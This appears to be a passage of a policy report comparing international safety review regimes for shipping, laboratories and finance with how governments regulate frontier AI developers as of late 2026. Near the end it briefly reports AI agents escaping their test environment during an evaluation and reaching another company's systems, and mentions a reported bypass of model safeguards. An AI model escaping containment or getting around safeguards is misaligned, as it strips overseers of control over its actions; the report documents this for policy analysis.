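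The result of an inspection also depends on who does it. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (2017) examined 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015, after European countries had adopted common rules. It found that countries still differed significantly in how often their inspectors recorded a deficiency or detained a ship. The size of the inspection team was related to the number of deficiencies and detentions. The owner of a ship in doubtful condition may therefore be able to choose a port with less strict inspections, as well as a less strict flag state.

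### Inspectors whom the shipowner pays

Most flag states don't have enough surveyors to inspect ships worldwide, so they delegate much of the work to classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards and certify that ships meet them. Shipowners choose a society and pay it, and insurers and charterers rely on its certificates. The same society may also inspect the ship for the flag state, so it is checking its own customer.

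In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke apart off western France and severely polluted the coast. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship both for its owner and for Malta. According to *ERIKA*, an account by the insurer ITIC, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that serious corrosion inside a ballast tank had made its structure collapse. The owner, Giuseppe Savarese, publicly blamed RINA and the Maltese registry. "I paid Rina to verify that my ship was in proper condition," he said, as quoted in Liability Risk and Insurance's *Savarese blames Rina*.

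RINA should presumably have found corrosion that bad. But in his complaint, Savarese treats a certificate as a substitute for the owner's duty to know the ship's condition. French courts eventually convicted RINA, Savarese, the ship's manager and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

*Others sink in Erika's wake*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reported that the *Erika* had also moved between four classification societies. The trade calls this "class-hopping". A society that demands expensive repairs may lose the shipowner to another society, just as a strict registry may lose the ship to another flag. The two kinds of competition can reinforce each other, because the flag state relies on the society's inspections.

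The European Union tightened its rules in several packages after the *Erika* and *Prestige* accidents, as Gard's *Third EU Maritime Safety Package* (2009) describes. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) puts the European Commission in charge of recognising the classification societies that member states may use. The Commission can require a society to correct its failures, fine it or withdraw recognition. According to the European Parliament, the reform also made the recognition criteria stricter and based them on quality and performance rather than size. The societies had to set up an independent body to certify their quality management, and a society must hand over a ship's history when the ship moves to a competitor.

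Shipowners still choose and pay the classification societies, so the conflict of interest remains, as it would if AI developers hired their own auditors. But the reforms made it riskier for a society to give in to a customer. The Paris MoU publishes each society's record, counting only detentions for faults that it attributes to the society. From 2023 to 2025, RINA had 25 such detentions in 6,878 inspections, which earned it the highest of four grades. The much smaller Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping had six in 106 inspections. An owner looking for a lenient inspector may still find one among the smaller societies, but a ship with a poorly rated society will attract more attention in European ports.

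### Ships outside both kinds of control

Since 2022 Russia has assembled a fleet of ageing tankers to get around Western sanctions on its energy exports. Iran uses similar methods. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how operators hide who owns a ship, switch off its tracking signal, register it with a permissive flag state or claim a false flag. They also change flags often, and this "flag-hopping" peaked in 2025.

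These ships are a safety problem as well as a sanctions problem. S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had violated sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, with an average age of 20 years. It cites figures from the classification society DNV showing that ships aged 20 or older accounted for 52 percent of ship incidents in 2024. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all ships are that old, but an old tanker that no one seriously inspects is clearly dangerous.

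A ship with a false flag has no real flag state. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that IMO listed 580 such ships by mid-2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025. Some tankers claimed to be registered in Syria or Myanmar, neither of which runs an international registry. AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges* cites an IMO note that 356 of the 529 ships on an earlier version of the list had no recognised classification society. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified more than 36 fake websites, including some that impersonated the registries, maritime authorities and classification societies that are supposed to check ships.

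Port inspections don't help much, because many of these ships sail through European waters without calling at a European port. The Paris MoU acknowledges that such ships fall outside its inspection system. Its strongest penalty, a ban from its members' ports, has no effect on an operator who never meant to use those ports. The countries along the route still face the risk of an oil spill.

Operators who used false flags risked having their ships boarded, because a ship without a valid nationality is stateless and a warship may board a stateless ship on the high seas. It normally may not board another country's ship. The United States, Britain and France began boarding, seizing or detaining falsely flagged ships in December 2025, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Shadow fleet ships moving sanctioned oil set to reflag to Russia*. Nearly 70 tankers had switched to the Russian flag since May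 2025, 40 of them after these operations began. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains that operators also had fewer flags to choose from, because more respectable registries had been refusing such ships.

According to *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), a paper from the Estonian think tank ICDS, registering in Russia removes the best legal ground that European coastal states had for boarding these tankers. It also makes Russia openly responsible for them, which it had previously avoided. Many of the tankers now come much closer to having the genuine link that Article 91 requires. Russia can presumably inspect them properly and order repairs, but it needs them to keep carrying its oil. Some have sailed through the English Channel with a military escort.

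## What makes a state act on a review it is free to ignore?

After the IAEA criticised Japan's nuclear inspections in 2007, little changed for nine years. Thailand, however, replaced its aviation department after ICAO published a safety concern about the country. Neither organisation could force a change, so enforcement power doesn't explain why the two states responded differently.

Treaty researchers have argued since the 1990s about why governments fall short of their commitments. One group thinks most of these governments are unable to do better without help, while the other thinks many would do better only if they faced a penalty. The answer matters for any review of how home states regulate frontier AI, because helping governments and penalizing them require different institutions.

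### Unable or unwilling

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties for years and rarely accept duties that don't suit them at all. Afterwards, officials usually follow the rules because that is less work than reassessing each time whether the rules serve the state's interests, and anyone who wants to break a rule has to persuade the rest of the government. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could prove it or its opposite. They ask, for example, how one would count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

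If states mostly mean to comply, most failures must have causes other than deliberate defiance. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a treaty's wording may be unclear, the government may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than critics allow.

The argument about capacity fits safety regimes particularly well. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that promises to cut sulphur pollution by 30 percent has to change what power stations and drivers do, so it has to pass a law, write detailed rules and build an agency that can enforce them. A state that promises safe reactors or airlines has the same problem.

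Some states lack the capacity even to write a report. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, as the treaty required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical assistance. The parties and the treaty's secretariat then worked hard to get the missing data, with some success. Chayes and Chayes prefer such remedies to sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

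Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can work without perfect compliance, just as American roads work although many people drive about ten miles an hour over the limit. This argument is less reassuring for safety, because one badly run reactor can cause a disaster even if average compliance is high. They partly allow for this by expecting states to tolerate less noncompliance when the stakes are higher.

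Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, doubt that good compliance records prove much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts, finds very few and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to promise, and if they don't expect anyone to enforce a treaty, they may agree only to things they would have done anyway.

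The equivalent of a difficult piece is a treaty with a lot of *depth*, which Downs and colleagues measure by how far governments have to change their behaviour compared with having no treaty at all. Deeper treaties usually make cheating more tempting. Suppose a state gains *G* once by breaking a rule, and other states respond by withdrawing cooperation worth *L* a year to it for *T* years. If it values each year's benefits at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the threat deters it only if

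*G* ≤ *L* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ)

With *d* at 0.95 and *L* at 3, deterring a gain of 10 takes four years of punishment. The sum in brackets cannot exceed 19, so even permanent punishment would not deter a gain of 60. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but no length of punishment can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

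Safety differs from tariffs because a government that neglects a reactor endangers its own people first, so it has good reasons to regulate the plant even if other governments do nothing. But its country pays the whole cost of an improvement, while other countries would suffer part of the damage from an accident. Some improvements will therefore be worthwhile for the region but not for the government that has to order them, and Downs and colleagues would expect friendly advice to fail in those cases.

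### One success, two explanations

Both sides have claimed the control of oil pollution from tankers as a success. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged many times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but almost all owners installed them.

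Researchers who share Chayes and Chayes's view credited transparency, since an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the right tanks. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could also detain or turn away a tanker that lacked the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

The tanks made violations visible and costly at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more. Both were probably necessary, because a port can't detain a ship for a discharge nobody saw, and an owner who risks no penalty has little reason to care about being seen.

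Downs and colleagues concede that states sometimes cooperate deeply without much enforcement, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also explain why governments often choose weak penalties. In trade, for example, political leaders want penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can still give in to an important domestic industry. States negotiating a safety regime may want the same.

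### What each account predicts

If Chayes and Chayes are right, we should expect most unimplemented recommendations from safety reviews to be vague or addressed to poor countries. Money, training, clearer wording and time should then solve most of the problem. If Downs and colleagues are right, we should expect that rich countries will also fail to implement recommendations that are expensive or that a powerful industry dislikes. A high rate of implementation might then mean only that the reviewers asked for very little.

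The safety regimes give each account some support. Japan could afford better nuclear inspections long before it introduced them, so a lack of capacity doesn't easily explain the delay. The plans left unfinished after IMO's audits in Africa fit either account. In ICAO's audits, scores for writing rules and training inspectors rose more than scores for making airlines fix problems. Downs and colleagues would expect this because enforcement upsets airlines, but enforcement also takes skilled staff, whom many authorities don't have.

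### Laboratories without outside inspectors

High-containment laboratories work with dangerous pathogens such as the Ebola virus, and an infection that escapes from one can spread to other countries. In 2004, two researchers caught SARS at a laboratory in Beijing, and the resulting outbreak killed the mother of one of them. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* as a reference standard, and each government decides how much of it to put into law. WHO teams inspect the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the known stocks of smallpox virus, but no international body routinely inspects all the other high-containment laboratories.

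WHO helps review each country's health security as a whole. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a treaty that governments revised after the 2003 SARS outbreak, states must be able to detect and respond to health emergencies, and WHO requires them to evaluate their own capacities every year. According to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* (2022), the response to this requirement was unsatisfactory at first, and WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016.

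*Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* (2022) describes the two steps of a JEE. The country's own experts assess it first, and then a team of outside specialists, including some from other countries, visits to make its own assessment. Governments take part voluntarily. The evaluation covers 19 technical areas and scores each indicator from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain).

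Laboratory biosafety and biosecurity form only one of these areas. A country with top marks in the other 18 and the lowest mark in this one would still average 4.8 out of 5. The evaluation also covers national arrangements, such as laws and training, and doesn't certify individual laboratories. A neighbouring country can therefore learn very little from a good overall score about whether a particular laboratory is safe.

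Countries in some regions were much more likely to volunteer than those in others. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) covers 96 countries with published evaluations. Of these, 44 were in WHO's African region, which has 47 members, and only two were in the Americas, which have 35. A likely reason is that a JEE leads to a national action plan, which a government can show to donors. If so, the prospect of help can persuade states to accept a review, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. This incentive is much weaker for rich countries, which have many of the high-containment laboratories.

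### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Researchers used the Covid-19 pandemic to test whether countries that had scored well beforehand did better during it. These studies did not test whether the evaluations had led anyone to change, and they did not directly address laboratory safety. They are still relevant because acting on a review won't help much if it measures the wrong things.

The first results were poor. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that neither JEE scores nor the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, a separate ranking by non-governmental researchers, was much use for predicting how quickly countries found their first case or how many deaths per million they had reported by 1 July 2020. The expected number of infected air passengers from China predicted the timing of the first case much better.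 JEE scores even had a weak positive correlation with deaths (0.37), so countries with higher scores tended to report more of them. Once Haider and colleagues adjusted for the share of people over 65 and other differences, JEE scores had no significant relationship with deaths in either direction.

Jain and colleagues compared Covid-19 with other infectious diseases in 91 countries, adjusting for differences such as age, access to health care and the strictness of government restrictions. Higher Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores were associated with significantly more Covid-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, but the relationship was not significant after six or twelve months. For other communicable diseases, each extra percentage point on the score was associated with roughly 3 percent fewer deaths in 2019. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious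 diseases* (2024) found a similar contrast in 96 countries, whose average score was 2.70 out of 5.

One explanation is that a JEE mainly records whether a country has policies, procedures and systems, rather than how good they are or how fast the country can expand them in a crisis. A laboratory network that copes well with cholera may be overwhelmed when much of the population needs a test in the same month. Political leaders also made many of the important decisions during Covid-19, and the JEE was not designed to assess their judgement.

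The largest of these studies, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), also found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infections or death rates among the infected. It covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and corrected for unreported cases and deaths, and for factors such as age and income. Infections were lower in countries with less corruption and in those where people trusted the government and one another more. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent. But it is very uncertain that the relationship is causal, and a visiting expert could hardly give a health ministry a two-year plan for raising trust.

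Other researchers have argued that the scores looked worse than they were because well-prepared countries count their dead more carefully. A country with few tests and poor death records will report few Covid-19 deaths even if many people died of it. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed much of the GHS Index's apparent failure to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in developed countries.

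*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows how much such corrections can matter. The figures below cover the first 300 days after each country's first reported case, with national income held constant. A ratio below 1 means countries with a higher index score had a lower death rate.

| Measure of Covid-19 deaths | Death rate ratio for each 10 percent on the GHS Index |
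|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 |
| Corrected for missing data | 0.93 |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 0.90 |

After both corrections, countries with higher JEE scores also had lower death rates, and the association was strongest for the detection part of the evaluation. Results also depend on the dates chosen. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the main EU countries and the United Kingdom, a higher index score was associated with more deaths early in the pandemic, had no relationship with deaths by the end of 2020, and was associated with fewer deaths by July 2021.

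The claim that prepared countries did worse probably arose mostly from errors in counting and timing. It is less clear that they did better. The confidence interval for the final ratio of 0.90 reaches 1.00, which would mean no effect, and Bollyky and colleagues found no benefit although they also corrected for missing deaths and age. The evidence that the scores reflect something useful is stronger for ordinary outbreaks, but countries with high scores may have other advantages that those studies didn't capture.

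A government can therefore conscientiously follow a well-organised review without much effect on the worst danger. In a similar example from Chayes and Chayes, members of the whaling convention kept to their commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The financial blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. Although money laundering is not a safety hazard, FATF has an unusually strong form of peer review. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing, mostly through regional bodies, even though the Recommendations are not a treaty.

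In a *mutual evaluation*, assessors from other countries check a country's laws against each Recommendation. They also judge how well the system works in practice, using 11 "immediate outcomes". A country with serious weaknesses usually has about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to put it on the "grey list". Grey-listed countries agree to an action plan with deadlines. FATF reserves its "black list" for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take measures against them. It doesn't ask for such measures against grey-listed countries, but foreign banks may still check customers from those countries more closely or stop dealing with them.

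Listing seems to change laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards. The effect depended on how closely a country was tied to international markets, which suggests that governments were responding to banks and investors. But a listed country also receives a specific plan, a timetable and a lot of attention from FATF, so some of the effect could come from clearer instructions rather than market pressure.

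Grey-listing probably does financial damage, but the size of that damage is very uncertain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that a grey-listed country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. That would be an enormous penalty, given that grey-listing is officially only closer monitoring. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki 2016) uses records of payments between banks and finds that listed countries received up to 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, with no change in the number they sent and little sign of an effect on trade. The two results are hard to reconcile because they measure different things, and both are hard to interpret because countries often get onto the list when they already have other problems that would worry investors.

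Critics say that governments respond by passing the laws FATF wants and then not applying them. FATF's own figures partly support this. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. About half of the 120 jurisdictions FATF had assessed had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were effective at it in practice.

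In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested whether firms follow the rules. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for a company that would keep its owner's identity secret. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries such as the United States. FATF had put several tax havens on its first blacklist in 2000, and it has never listed the United States. So outside pressure may improve practice as well as law, but the states with the most influence over the list face much less of that pressure.

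Downs and colleagues would expect governments to respond to a costly listing, but probably with as little effort as possible, and passing a new law usually takes less effort than enforcing it for years. FATF added the 11 outcomes to its evaluations in 2013 partly for this reason, but an assessor who visits for two weeks will still find it easier to check a law than to judge how often banks ignore it.

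### Five regimes compared

The table compares the arrangements for nuclear power, aviation, shipping, laboratories and finance.

| Regime | Legal duty to report | Can a state refuse review? | Publication | Measurable criteria | Outside consequence | Help for weak states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes, before each review meeting | Not the treaty review, though some stay away; missions need an invitation | Most national reports, but not the findings on each country | Few | None under the treaty | Expert missions and some technical cooperation |
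| Aviation | Yes, for departures from ICAO's standards | Hardly; ICAO has audited almost all its members | Scores and unresolved safety concerns | Several hundred audit questions | Airlines can lose routes or access to markets | Some, from ICAO and other states |
| Shipping | Yes, including a plan after an audit | Not the IMO audit; ships can avoid inspection by avoiding a port | Port inspection records; audit reports only if the state agrees | Audit standard and detention rates | Ports can detain or ban ships | Available from IMO on request |
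| Laboratories | Yes, a yearly self-evaluation of health security | Yes | Many JEE reports | Scores from 1 to 5, but for countries and not for laboratories | None | Action plans that donors can support |
| Finance | No treaty duty, but members commit themselves to report | Not in practice | Evaluations and lists | Ratings for 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes | Banks and investors may withdraw | Training, advice and agreed timetables |

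Five regimes are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially because some features occur together. Aviation and finance, for example, have detailed criteria, published results and outside consequences, while the nuclear treaty has little of any of them. Better evidence comes from cases where one feature changed while most other things stayed the same.

Of the possible reasons a state acts on a review, outside consequences have the strongest evidence. The EU got eight Soviet-designed reactors closed by making closure a condition of membership. Tanker owners installed expensive tanks when ports could turn their ships away. But these consequences work only on a state or company that wants what it could lose. Tanzania remains on the Paris MoU's black list despite them, and they barely affect tankers that never call at European ports.

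Measurable criteria probably help too, mainly by making a penalty possible. A port needs a definite fault before it can detain a ship, and the American aviation authority could defend its downgrades because it used ICAO's standards. But governments concentrate on whatever the reviewers measure. Both FATF and ICAO have found it easier to get governments to pass new laws than to enforce them properly.

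Help plausibly makes a difference where a state lacks staff or money, and reporting under the Montreal Protocol improved after its members received more attention and support. But few studies separate the effects of help from those of pressure, and some bodies, such as FATF, provide both at once.

The evidence that publishing reviews makes states act on them is mostly correlational. The regimes that publish the clearest judgements about each state also tend to be the ones in which other states or markets respond to those judgements. JEEs could help test whether publication alone is enough, because WHO publishes many of the reports and nobody penalises a low score. The Covid-19 studies don't test this, because they compare scores with deaths and don't record which recommendations each country carried out.

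A legal duty to take part, on its own, seems to matter least. States were slow to send WHO the evaluations they owed it, and some parties to the nuclear convention still send no report. FATF's Recommendations are not backed by a treaty, yet governments rewrite their banking laws to get off its list.

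## What safety duties do states now place on frontier AI developers?

A government needs a safety system before it can usefully report on one to other countries. Judging by nuclear power, such a system needs a law that makes the developer responsible, a regulator that has staff and powers and doesn't also promote the industry, and someone to check the developer's claims. By December 2026, the European Union had most of these elements for frontier AI, and three American states had some of them. The US federal government had a lot of influence over developers but almost no law. China tested models before public release, though mainly for other dangers, and Britain had skilled testers but no law for them to apply.

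### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest duty. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer makes. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Because of the duty to mitigate, a developer could break the law even if it followed its published safety plan.

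The practical detail is in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. A state that departs from the IAEA's nuclear standards is supposed to give its peers a similar explanation, but the Commission can reject a company's explanation and act on that decision.

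The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

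The AI Office's main weakness is its limited independence. It is part of the European Commission, which also funds European AI and wants it to grow. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima because it was part of the energy ministry. The conflict is probably milder for the AI Office because most of the developers it oversees are American, but that also exposes the Commission to pressure from the US government.

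### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for these companies.

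The framework has to explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the developer decides what counts as enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the state laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. If one company promises a weak test and carries it out, while another promises a demanding test and skips it once, only the second has broken its framework. The school orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example could likewise avoid mistakes by choosing easier music.

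New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining powerful companies.

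Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits. California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in autumn 2026. These laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That process should make it harder for unqualified firms to sell clean reports, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

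It is unclear how long these laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The US Constitution bars states from signing treaties, so if there were an international review of frontier AI, the federal government would have to present state laws that it had tried to remove.

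### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government's main instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

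The NSA decides using a classified test of cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a biological weapon might never qualify. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't check how the rest works (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any kind of peer review would require an answer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which officials keep the tests secret but publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the review covers them.

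The government has done more than the order suggests. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that someone could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Later that month, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

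The critics are probably right about the pressure, but informal pressure is a poor substitute for a licence. A developer that wants to challenge a decision has no published criteria to cite, and a future administration could drop the arrangement without asking Congress. Just Security argues that a mandatory system would need statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, so a developer that refused to cooperate might win in court.

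On 29 September the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee both. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Accord leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time".

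CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. That is forgivable in a new system, but the companies will also write the standards, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing either date.

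### A small testing centre with a difficult job

The United States has a specialist body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the Commerce Department and tests models with developers' cooperation. The administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

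AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its safety assessments. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some thought this might bring the center more influence and money. Critics feared that it would let politics affect the findings, and without published assessments it would be hard to tell if that had happened.

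Promotion and safety are also closely linked at the top of the federal government. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology. The force is considering mandatory incident reports. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton's comparison with early aviation, in which "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." His history is accurate but doesn't help his case, because Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mandate in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida led critics to attack the agency's double role.

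Clayton also argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. These laws may well make developers more careful, but they mostly apply after harm has occurred, and nuclear regulators would not accept a promise of compensation in place of a safety case.

### What Congress might add

Several bills would give the federal government real powers. The table compares four of them with the proposal in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

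| Proposal | Who would check | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
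| American AI Security Act | NSA | Generally make release depend on its recommendations |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus private assessors that it certifies | Require an evaluation and recommend changes, but not block a release |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

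According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would now override stronger state laws. A weak federal law that replaced the state ones could require developers to report less than they must today.

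Time limits are a less obvious problem. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline. OpenAI wants the same rule for CAISI, even when a shortage of staff or hardware causes the delay. Companies have a fair complaint if an agency can stall them indefinitely. But under such a rule, Congress or the White House could weaken the review by underfunding the reviewer, and $10 million a year is already very little. ARI's proposal would cover only developers that spend at least ten times that a year on training.

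None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November, and compulsory rules have support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and his administration has just chosen a voluntary approach.

### Britain and China

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, although Google is American. The Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI still listed no bill to do so. The AI Security Institute publishes research and tests frontier models, which developers let it access by agreement. It is probably the strongest government testing body, but it can't stop a release or require a developer to provide a model. It is also part of the government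 department responsible for growing the AI industry.

China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and officials test the model before the public can use it. American law has no pre-release check this strong. However, China's main technical standard mostly covers content and individual rights, beginning with material that violates "core socialist values". A 2025 government framework discusses weapons and the loss of human control, but it isn't binding. The regulator is powerful, and the courts and press can do little to challenge its decisions.

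The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The incidents of summer 2026 make this a serious gap. In July, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Biometric Update notes that this incident and similar ones all happened before the systems reached customers. SB 53 partly covers such cases, because it requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before the July incident, proposed mandatory reports on incidents involving "deployed models", which would not have covered the escape of its own agents unless that term includes models under test.

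### How the laws use outside standards

The first item on SB 53's list of what a framework must contain is a description of how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer doesn't have to adopt any particular standard, and could presumably comply by explaining that it had considered one and found it unsuitable. But if it claims to follow a standard, it must do so, because the law requires it to follow its own framework and forbids false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

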